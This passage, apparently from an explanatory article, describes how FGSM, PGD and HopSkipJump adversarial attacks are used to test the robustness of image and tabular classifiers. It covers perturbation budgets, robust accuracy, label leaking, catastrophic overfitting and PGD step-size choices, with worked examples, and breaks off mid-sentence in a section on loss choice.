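# FGSM, PGD and HopSkipJump as robustness tests for image and tabular classifiers

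## What a robustness test with adversarial attacks measures

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a search for a small change to an input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Developers and researchers run such attacks on their own models to test robustness, and treat the outcome as a measure of how much interference a model withstands. Three common attacks are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and HopSkipJump. Most work on them concerns image classifiers, but they can also be used on models of tabular data, where each input is a row of a table.

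*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) credits Christian Szegedy and colleagues with discovering that a slight change to an image, often too small to detect, could change how a neural network classifies it. Random testing would rarely find such inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing even one failure. An attack searches for failures deliberately, so it estimates how the model behaves in the worst case.

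### Scores, loss and gradient

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers called features, and returns one label from a fixed set of classes. The features might be the pixel brightnesses of a greyscale image or the column values of one row in a table. A neural network first computes a raw number for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the class with the highest score becomes the predicted label.

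The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as a model with parameters θ does worse on input x with correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the model's score for the correct class. A score of 0.7 gives a loss of about 0.36, and a score of 0.4 gives about 0.92. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise it.

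The gradient of the loss with respect to the input x, written ∇ₓL, shows which changes to x raise the loss. It holds one number per feature, the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases. Suppose an input has three features and the gradient is (2, −1, 0.5). Raising the first feature by 0.01 adds about 0.02 to the loss, and lowering the second by 0.01 adds about 0.01. These estimates hold only near x, because the gradient changes as x changes. Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, also computes this one efficiently.

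### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input changed within stated limits so that the classifier mislabels it. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a wrong label chosen in advance, which is harder. Sometimes only one direction of error matters. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where a defender worries about malicious programs classified as benign but hardly at all about benign programs classified as malicious.

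The limits are usually stated as a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attack may make, measured in some norm. The vector δ lists the changes to the features. Two norms matter here.

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. For δ = (0.2, −0.1, 0.2) it is 0.2.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. For the same δ it is √(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 0.3.

An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every feature at once, each by up to ε. An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones. The same number therefore allows very different changes under the two norms. The small colour images of CIFAR-10, a standard test set, have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 features, and changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

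A budget also needs an input scale. If pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 allows each pixel to change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. If they run from 0 to 255, the same ε allows almost no change. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255 as the most common setting for CIFAR-10.

Choosing ε means assuming that a change of that size leaves the true class unchanged. This assumption fails when ε is too large. Carlini and colleagues point out that with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn any image into a solid grey square, so no classifier could do better than guessing. They also concede that norm-bounded changes are a poor match for real threats, but defend the setting because it is exact enough to test and because a model that fails there will almost certainly fail under more realistic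 conditions too.

### Three levels of access

How an attacker can search depends on what the attacker can see. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, distinguish three levels of access.

FGSM and PGD both need white-box access, which gives the attacker the whole model, including its parameters, and lets them compute gradients. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM, which takes one step along the sign of the gradient. PGD takes many smaller steps and returns to the permitted region after each. It is the main tool in the experiments of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017).

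With score access, the attacker submits inputs, called queries, and receives a score for each class. The attacker cannot read the gradient but can estimate it by changing the input slightly and recording how the scores change. None of the three attacks uses this level of access.

With label access, the attacker learns only the predicted label for each query. Attacks that rely on this access are called decision-based attacks. Most small changes to an input leave the label unchanged and so reveal very little. Queries near the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes, reveal more, so HopSkipJump searches there. Many taxonomies, including that of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, group score access and label access together as "black-box", in contrast to white-box access.

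A white-box attacker can do everything that a label-only attacker can, and more. Robustness to all white-box attacks therefore implies robustness to black-box ones, but the converse does not hold. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the model and its defences work, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A model that withstands one white-box attack may still fail against a black-box one. For example, HopSkipJump can succeed where PGD fails if the model's gradients are useless to an attacker, a condition called gradient masking.

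### Fixed budget or minimum distance

The three attacks also differ in their objectives. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts gradient-based attacks into fixed-budget and minimum-norm families, and this division also fits HopSkipJump.

FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks. The tester sets ε beforehand, and the attack tries to solve

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

For each input, the test records whether the attack found an adversarial example within ε. The loss is only a stand-in for the misclassification that the attacker wants. For example, suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. Scores of (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) have the same cross-entropy loss because the correct class gets 0.40 in both, but the model is right only in the first case. An attack can also raise the loss considerably without changing the predicted label.

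HopSkipJump is a minimum-distance attack. No budget goes in, and the attack tries to solve

minimise ‖δ‖ such that the label of x + δ differs from the label of x.

HopSkipJump starts from an input that the model already labels differently from x, which may look nothing like x, and moves closer to x step by step. The result is the distance between x and the final input. A success rate without a distance limit is uninformative, because any attack should then succeed on every input, if necessary by replacing it with a member of another class. Chen and colleagues therefore report the median distance over a set of test images.

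### From distances to robust accuracy

A tester who has run PGD and HopSkipJump on the same model holds a percentage from one and a list of distances from the other. To compare them, choose ε and count a HopSkipJump result as a success when its distance is at most ε, in the same norm and on the same input scale as the PGD run. Both attacks then have a success rate at ε, and a formula that Chen and colleagues state turns it into robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack:

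robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate among correctly classified inputs).

Clean accuracy is the accuracy on unchanged inputs. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 unchanged test inputs correctly, for a clean accuracy of 90%. If the attack succeeds on 70% of those 900, the model misclassifies 630 of them and still gets 270 right, so its robust accuracy is 0.90 × 0.30 = 27%.

The success rate above is measured among correctly classified inputs, but some papers use a different definition. Cinà and colleagues compute it over all inputs and count one that the model already gets wrong as a success at distance zero. In the example, that gives 100 + 630 = 730 successes out of 1,000, and robust accuracy is 1 − 0.73, again 27%. Someone who mistakes the 70% for a share of all inputs will report a robust accuracy of 30% instead of 27%, and someone who puts the 73% into the formula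 above will report about 24%.

If HopSkipJump has minimised the ℓ2 distance, the tester can still measure the ℓ∞ size of each perturbation, and any that falls within an ℓ∞ budget gives a valid adversarial example for that budget. But counting these will probably underestimate how many inputs have one, because the attack was not minimising the ℓ∞ distance.

One run of a minimum-distance attack gives the success rate at every budget ε. If the attack finds distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.12 for five correctly classified inputs, its success rate is 40% at ε = 0.03 and 80% at ε = 0.05. The median distance, 0.04, is the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on at least half the inputs. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, cite this coverage of all budgets as the main advantage of such attacks for evaluation.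 Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, argue that accuracy as a function of the budget gives a more complete picture than accuracy at one point. With PGD, the tester must rerun the attack for each ε or search over budgets separately for each input.

### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

A model's true robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example within ε. An attack estimates this share by searching for adversarial examples. Finding one proves that the model is not robust on that input, but the attack can also miss examples that exist.

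A successful attack proves that the classifier can be fooled on that input. Anyone can verify this by submitting the changed input, reading the label and measuring the size of the change, however the attacker found it. A failed attack shows only that this search, with these settings, found nothing. The search may have stopped too early or reached a local peak of the loss, or the code may contain a bug. Because an attack may miss inputs that another attack could break, the accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

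Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because establishing it means showing that no attack works, and nobody can run every attack. Computing the worst case exactly is usually intractable. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a partial check on the attack's search. The tester modifies the defended model so that it is vulnerable by construction, then runs the same attack on the modified version. If the attack finds no adversarial examples there, it is too weak to support a robustness claim about the original model.

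The bound can lie far above the true robust accuracy or close to it. Defensive distillation, an early defence that retrains a network on the scores of a first one, cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks and found adversarial examples for every image they tried on the distilled networks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) applied a set of four attacks to published defences and obtained a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, by more than 10% in 13 of 49 cases and by more than 30% in 8. Other estimates have held up well. Pintor and colleagues list a claimed accuracy of 44.7% at 8/255 for a CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, and a best later evaluation of 44.0%. A single measurement does not show whether the gap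 is large or small.

An attack with more access to the model does not always give a tighter bound on robust accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits (one whose training included adversarial examples) at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They report a success rate of 7.4% for the basic iterative method, a white-box attack nearly identical to PGD, and 11.0% for HopSkipJump with 50,000 queries per image. They convert the 11.0% to a robust accuracy of 87.58%, which implies a clean accuracy of about 98.4%, so the white-box result corresponds to a robust accuracy of roughly 91%. Both figures are valid upper bounds on the classifier's robust accuracy, and the lower one is more informative. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports a much wider gap on another adversarially trained digit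 classifier, over 22% between the bounds from PGD and its own attack.

A tester with several attacks should therefore count an input as broken if any of them breaks it. Suppose that in the earlier example a second attack breaks only 540 of the 900 correctly classified inputs, but 90 of those are inputs the first attack missed. The first attack broke 630, so together they break 720, which lowers the bound from 27% to 18%. Averaging the two attacks' results would hide this drop.

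Accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, so it cannot reliably rank models. If one model keeps 50% accuracy under PGD and another keeps 40%, the second may still be more robust, because PGD may work better against it than against the first.

A formal certificate, unlike an attack, proves that no adversarial example exists within ε of a given input. The share of inputs that are both certified and correctly classified is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy that holds against any future attack. Such proofs cover only the inputs examined, and Carlini and colleagues note that they are often computationally infeasible for networks not designed to be verified, even those of modest size.

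## FGSM: one step along the sign of the gradient

The fast gradient sign method replaces the loss with a linear approximation and solves the fixed-budget problem exactly for that approximation. It needs only one gradient per input, so it takes the least computation of the three attacks. Its result depends on how accurate the approximation is, and training a network on FGSM examples can make the approximation very inaccurate.

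### Deriving the step

Write g for the gradient ∇ₓL(θ, x, y). Near x,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The term L(θ, x, y) does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible. Under an ℓ∞ budget each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others. The best choice is therefore δᵢ = ε where gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative, which gives

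x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The function sign replaces each number with +1, −1 or 0. Many papers write J instead of L for the loss.

The predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). For the gradient (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.01, the change is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01) and the predicted rise is 0.035. The third feature moves as far as the first, although its gradient is a quarter as large, because ε limits each feature separately.

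Under an ℓ2 budget the features share one allowance. The sum is then largest when δ points in the same direction as g, so the step becomes x′ = x + ε · g/‖g‖₂. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, compare this version with several other one-step attacks. Some of these are targeted. To push x towards a chosen wrong class t, the attacker lowers the loss for t, which reverses the sign:

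x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)).

One option for t is the class the network scores lowest, and Kurakin and colleagues use this least-likely-class step in many of their experiments.

The new input x′ may fall outside the valid range. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.95 raised by 0.1 becomes 1.05, so implementations clip it to 1. Clipping only moves a feature back towards its original value, so x′ stays within the budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the clipped step is still the best step for the linear approximation, since each feature moves as far as the budget and the valid range allow. Under an ℓ2 budget, clipping leaves some of the budget unused.

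### A worked example

Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes. It computes a score z = w·x + b and predicts class 1 if z is positive and class 0 if it is negative. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score into a probability for class 1.

For w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = −0.5 and x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), the score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4, which gives class 1 a probability of about 0.599. If class 1 is correct, the prediction is right and the loss is about 0.513.

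The gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.599)·w, or about (−0.803, 0.401, −0.201), and its signs are (−1, +1, −1). With ε = 0.15, FGSM lowers the first and third features by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.15:

x′ = (0.45, 0.55, 0.05).

The new score is 0.9 − 0.55 + 0.025 − 0.5 = −0.125, and the model now predicts class 0.

Each unit of ε lowers the score by |2| + |−1| + |0.5| = 3.5. The score therefore reaches zero at ε = 0.4/3.5, or about 0.114, and any larger budget flips the label. Each unit of an ℓ2 budget lowers the score by at most the Euclidean length of w, about 2.29. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary is therefore 0.4/2.29, or about 0.175, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.15 is too small to change the prediction.

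No other attack with the same budget can raise this model's loss more than FGSM does. The loss depends on x only through the score, and it always rises as the score falls. FGSM moves every feature as far as permitted in the direction that lowers the score, so it reaches the lowest score within the budget. This holds even though the loss is curved and the linear approximation underestimates its rise at ε = 0.15 (0.211 predicted, 0.245 actual). For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, so it measures the true robust accuracy.

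With three or more classes, this guarantee fails even for a linear model, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss combines the weights of all the classes. An exact test takes a separate step for each wrong class j, along the sign of wⱼ − w_y, where wⱼ and w_y are the weight vectors of class j and the correct class.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues generalised this arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist. If a linear model has n features and its weights have average size m, the FGSM step changes the score by εmn. This change grows with n even though the ℓ∞ size of the step stays at ε.

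Suppose ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1. With three features, the score changes by 0.003. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image of a handwritten digit, it changes by 0.784, and with the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image, by about 3.07. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all 784 weights have the same size and each pixel moves up or down at random, the typical change in the score is εm√n, or 0.028, which is 28 times smaller. The argument assumes that the weights do not shrink as the number of features grows.

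Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas earlier researchers had attributed this to extreme nonlinearity or overfitting. Many popular designs consist of piecewise linear units because these are easier to train, so an attack derived for a linear model should also fool a network. As evidence, they increased ε along the FGSM direction for one MNIST digit. The logits changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong prediction persisted over a wide range of ε.

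"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) also reports FGSM's results on MNIST, with pixels from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25. A softmax classifier, which is a linear model with one score per class, misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%. FGSM raised the error rate of a logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. An ε of 0.25 is large, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits. The models were small and had no defence.

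Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a maxout network on a loss that gave equal weight to clean inputs and FGSM examples, which they regenerated as the network changed. Its error rate under FGSM was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% without this training. A network trained instead with each pixel randomly shifted up or down by ε still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. However, the 17.9% was measured with the same attack used in training, and later work showed that such figures can be misleading.

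### Where the single step misses

In a network with several layers, the slope of the loss can change sign within the budget. Suppose the loss along one feature is 1 + 4δ − 40δ². The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 raises the feature by 0.1. This step overshoots the peak loss of 1.1 at δ = 0.05 and returns the loss to its starting value of 1.

Accuracy under a one-step attack can rise with the budget, although true robust accuracy cannot, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an undefended Inception v3 image classifier on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with a single step towards the least likely class. Accuracy was 27.2% at ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and 29.5% at ε = 16. Taking many small steps towards the least likely class at ε = 16 reduced a comparable network's accuracy to 0.7%.

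The gap is smaller but persists in networks trained to be robust. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples. The network then classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 88.7% of FGSM examples at ε = 8. It therefore misclassified at least 12% of the images when they were clean but classified them correctly after the attack.

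They called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, and a single step changes the image simply and predictably, so the network can learn to infer the label from the change. The effect disappeared when they used iterative attacks or attacks that did not use the true label. They recommend replacing the true label in the formula with the network's prediction. The two labels are the same for any input the network classifies correctly, so at test time the replacement changes the attack only on inputs the network already gets wrong. The formula for robust accuracy counts those inputs as errors anyway, so its result can never exceed clean accuracy.

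*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack did not use true labels, so the true label may not be the whole explanation. The paper suggests that after one-step training, a step along the gradient can lower the loss at some budgets, making the image easier to classify.

### Networks trained on one-step examples

Training on one-step examples can reduce the training loss in two ways. The network may become robust, so that no input within the budget has a high loss. Or the loss surface may curve so sharply around each training input that the gradient there is misleading, and FGSM produces harmless inputs while harmful ones remain within the budget. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) shows that both outcomes minimise the training loss, because the parameters being trained also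 determine how well the attack works.

They found the misleading kind of solution in the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on least-likely-class steps. The single step reached on average 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an undefended Inception v3, but 7% on the trained network. The average gradient was larger in the trained network than in the undefended one, so the loss surface had not become flat.

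The single step overstated the trained network's robustness. At ε = 16/256, it raised the error rate only from 22.0% on clean images to 26.6%. Tramèr and colleagues then used half the budget for a random step and the other half for a gradient step from the new point. This raised the error rate to 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for two gradient steps without the random one. Examples made on a different, undefended network, without the trained network's gradients, caused 36.3% error, which is also more than the single step caused.

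A possible early sign of this problem appeared in 2014. The adversarially trained maxout network misclassified 17.9% of the FGSM examples made with its own gradients, but 19.6% of those made with the gradients of the network without adversarial training.

Networks trained against a one-step attack can remain vulnerable to iterative ones. Kurakin and colleagues report that at ε = 16 their network was 73.9% accurate under the one-step attack used in training, but 1.5% accurate under the iterative version. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training at large budgets gave no robustness to PGD. They consider FGSM reasonable to train against at small budgets, where the loss is often close to linear.

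The damage also depends on the network. In MNIST experiments at ε = 0.3, Tramèr and colleagues trained one design on FGSM examples and measured 4.3% error under FGSM and 40.6% when a random step came first. A version of the same design that randomly dropped input pixels during training had error rates of 11.6% and 11.1% on the same two attacks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM remained attractive for training because it takes little compute. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that it could produce robust networks if each attack began at a random point within the budget. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them against 50-step PGD with 10 restarts.

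| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean input, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 min |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 min |

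The networks that ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD had first gained some robustness, then lost it within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data) while continuing to resist FGSM. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. By stopping training before the collapse, they obtained 38.86% accuracy under PGD even without a random start.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked the collapse during training without a random start. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone monitoring only FGSM accuracy would have seen a large improvement just as the network lost its robustness.

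The two groups disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it adds variety. Without it, FGSM changes every feature by ε or −ε (or leaves it alone where the gradient is zero), so the network never trains on nonzero changes smaller than ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD training to changes of ±ε. The network kept 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential.

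They argue that the random start helps because it makes the total change shorter on average, which keeps it where the linear approximation is more accurate. In support, they trained with plain FGSM and a smaller step of 7/255. With early stopping, this gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. In their experiments, the random start raised the largest workable training budget only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under attack was 0%.

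Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how linear the loss is by comparing the gradient at x with the gradient at a random point within the budget. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if the loss is linear there and close to 0 if the gradients are nearly perpendicular. The cosine fell sharply at the collapse. Adding a term to the training loss to keep the cosine high prevented catastrophic overfitting in their experiments, including at larger budgets.

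*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, a few one-step training examples already have a lower loss than the clean inputs they came from. This resembles the explanation of label leaking, in which the step makes images easier to classify.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a network's parameters every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under a weak three-step PGD also rose, to 86%, so that test missed the collapse. This qualifies the advice of Wong and colleagues, who detected collapses by running five steps of PGD on a single training batch. A short check can work, but high accuracy under very few steps is weak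 evidence that no collapse has occurred.

Researchers still don't agree on what causes the collapse. Pan attributes it to parameter drift that barely affects the training loss, while *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, a pattern in the input that triggers a learned response. *SORA* (2026) sorts earlier remedies into groups, including extra noise and step sizes that adapt during training. Pan's remedy resets the parameters to their running average when accuracy under PGD drops. It prevented collapse in every run on three image datasets, but Pan notes that the failure has reappeared after each earlier fix.

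### What an FGSM result can support

If FGSM makes the model misclassify most test inputs at the chosen perturbation budget, this proves that the model is not robust. The test requires only one gradient computation per input.

FGSM is also a good first check of the test code. On an undefended image network, accuracy should drop sharply at a standard budget. If it barely changes, the budget may be on the wrong input scale, or the gradient may not be reaching the input. If it rises, the sign may be reversed. Logistic regression allows a stricter check, because the score must move towards the wrong class by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights before clipping.

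FGSM can generate adversarial examples for training with little computation. Wong and colleagues estimate that an epoch of FGSM training takes about as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training, whereas the computation for PGD training grows with the number of steps. Anyone who trains with FGSM needs to test the model regularly with a multi-step attack, because FGSM itself will not reveal a collapse in robustness.

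High accuracy under FGSM does not show that a nonlinear model is robust. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 for a defence tested only with FGSM. No classifier can do better than guessing once ε reaches 0.5, so the figure cannot reflect real robustness.

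## PGD: repeated steps with projection

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works on the same fixed-budget problem as FGSM, but it takes many small steps and computes a new gradient before each one. It can therefore follow a loss that curves within the budget. But the tester has to choose a step size, a number of steps, a starting point and a loss, and a poor choice of any of these can make a fragile model look robust.

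### The inner maximisation problem

Mądry and colleagues write robust training as one problem with two levels:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

The average is over the training examples. The maximum in brackets is the inner maximisation problem, which is to find the change within the budget that increases the loss most for a given input. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts θ so that the loss stays low even under that change. Testing a finished model involves only the inner problem, with θ fixed.

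PGD is a general method for minimising a function over a restricted region. The attack applies it to the negative of the loss, so each step of "descent" raises the loss. A neural network's loss can have many local peaks within the budget, and PGD may stop at one that is not the highest.

### The algorithm

Under an ℓ∞ budget, one run of PGD goes as follows.

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each feature of x, and clip the result to the valid range. This is the random start, x⁰.
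2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point xᵗ.
3. Move every feature by the step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the new point onto the ε-ball, the set of all points within ε of the original input x.
5. Clip every feature to the valid range.
6. Check the predicted label. If it is wrong, record a success and stop. Otherwise return to step 2 until the run has used all its steps.

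If the run fails, the tester can restart it from a new random point. The attack breaks an input if any point in any run is an adversarial example. In one line, each step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where Π stands for the projection and the clipping.

Projection replaces a point outside the ball with the nearest point inside it. Under ℓ∞, it clips each δᵢ to the range from −ε to ε. Under ℓ2, it multiplies the whole change δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ if ‖δ‖₂ is greater than ε. For example, if ε = 0.1 and δ = (0.15, −0.04, 0.08), the ℓ∞ projection is (0.1, −0.04, 0.08), which alters only the first feature. The ℓ2 length of δ is about 0.175, so the ℓ2 projection multiplies every feature's change by about 0.573 and gives about (0.086, −0.023, 0.046).

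The step also depends on the norm. Under ℓ2, PGD usually moves by α · g/‖g‖₂ instead of α · sign(g), where g is the gradient.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, had already introduced the basic iterative method, which uses the same signed step and projection as PGD but starts at the clean input. They used steps of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) of them, which is 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. This was enough for a pixel to reach the edge of the ball while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

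Authors use the names loosely. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) describes the earlier attack as a variant of PGD that starts from a zero perturbation, and Carlini and Wagner call it iterative gradient sign. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) starts the attack at the clean input and calls it PGD. A published PGD result is therefore hard to reproduce unless the paper states where the search began.

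### An example where FGSM fails

The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, so a negative margin means an error. Suppose an attacker can change one feature by at most 1 in either direction, and the margin is

m(δ) = 0.4 − 2δ + 2δ².

The margin's slope is −2 + 4δ. At δ = 0 this is −2, so the attacker should raise δ. FGSM uses the whole budget in one step and reaches δ = 1, where the margin is 0.4 again and the model is still right.

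Starting from the clean input with α = 0.25, PGD first reaches δ = 0.25, where the margin is 0.025. The slope there is −1, so PGD continues in the same direction to δ = 0.5, where the margin is −0.1 and the model makes an error. The model errs for every δ between about 0.28 and 0.72, a range that FGSM skips.

PGD can also fail on this model if its settings are wrong.

- With α = 0.02 and ten steps, it only gets to δ = 0.2, where the margin is still 0.08.
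- With α = 0.8, it moves to δ = 0.8, where the margin is 0.08 and the slope is positive. The next step takes it back to 0, and it alternates between these two points however many steps it takes. A random start at δ = −0.3 would break the pattern, because the first step would land on 0.5.
- With α = 0.45, the first step gives an error (a margin of −0.095), but the second reaches δ = 0.9, where the model is right again. Code that examines only the last point of a two-step run would report a failure.

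The algorithm checks the label after every step because of the last case. Doldo and colleagues note that the standard PGD code in three common libraries, including ART, did not check for success during a run.

### Step size and number of steps

PGD can move a feature from its starting value by at most α times the number of steps. This product should exceed ε so that PGD can reach the edge of the ball. Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, a total of 0.4 for ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they trained with 7 steps of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, a total of 14 for ε = 8.

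With a random start, 2ε is a safer minimum than ε for the total distance the steps can cover. If ε is 8, a pixel that starts 8 below its original value has to move 16 to end up 8 above it. A total above 2ε is useful because the gradient's sign may change along the way, which wastes some of the movement.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) shows what happens on tabular data when the product is too small. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked a small neural network that detects network intrusions. They standardised the features to a standard deviation of 1 and averaged the network's accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3. PGD always took ten steps.

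| Attack | Most a feature can move before projection | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε | 0.713 |
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.724 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.679 |
| PGD, α = 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.674 |

PGD was weaker than FGSM at the three smallest step sizes and stronger at the two largest. The change comes at the first step size where ten steps can cover the largest budget. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to projection at small budgets and to the standardised features. A simpler explanation, which would also hold for images, is that the smaller steps could not cover the full budget. Ten steps of 0.01, for example, add up to 0.1, which is less than most of the budgets they tested. They recommend α = ε divided by the number of steps, which reaches the edge of the budget from a clean start only if the gradient signs never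 change.

Steps can also be too large for the ball. With α = 2ε, every feature with a nonzero gradient lands on an edge, so PGD visits only the corners and never a point like δ = 0.5 in the example above. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein compared step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). The best choice varied between models but was most often ε/4 with momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. A step of 2ε was much worse on most models but the best on a few defences with unreliable gradients, where it makes PGD behave like a random search.

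Doldo and colleagues studied the alternating pattern in real networks. Because PGD uses a fixed step size and only the sign of the gradient, it can reach only a limited set of points, and near the edge of the ball it often returns to one it has already visited. It then repeats the same steps, because the gradient at a given point is always the same. On one CIFAR-10 network, they recorded a two-point cycle that began after 845 steps and a four-point cycle that began after 934.

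A tester can reduce the dependence on one step size by running PGD with several. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) runs PGD from each start with step sizes of ε/4 and ε/10, adds the result of a single step to the candidates, and keeps whichever change lowers the margin most.

### Which loss to maximise

Cross-entropy can leave PGD without a direction to follow. Write p_y for the score of the correct class, pᵢ for the scores of the others and z for the logits. The gradient is

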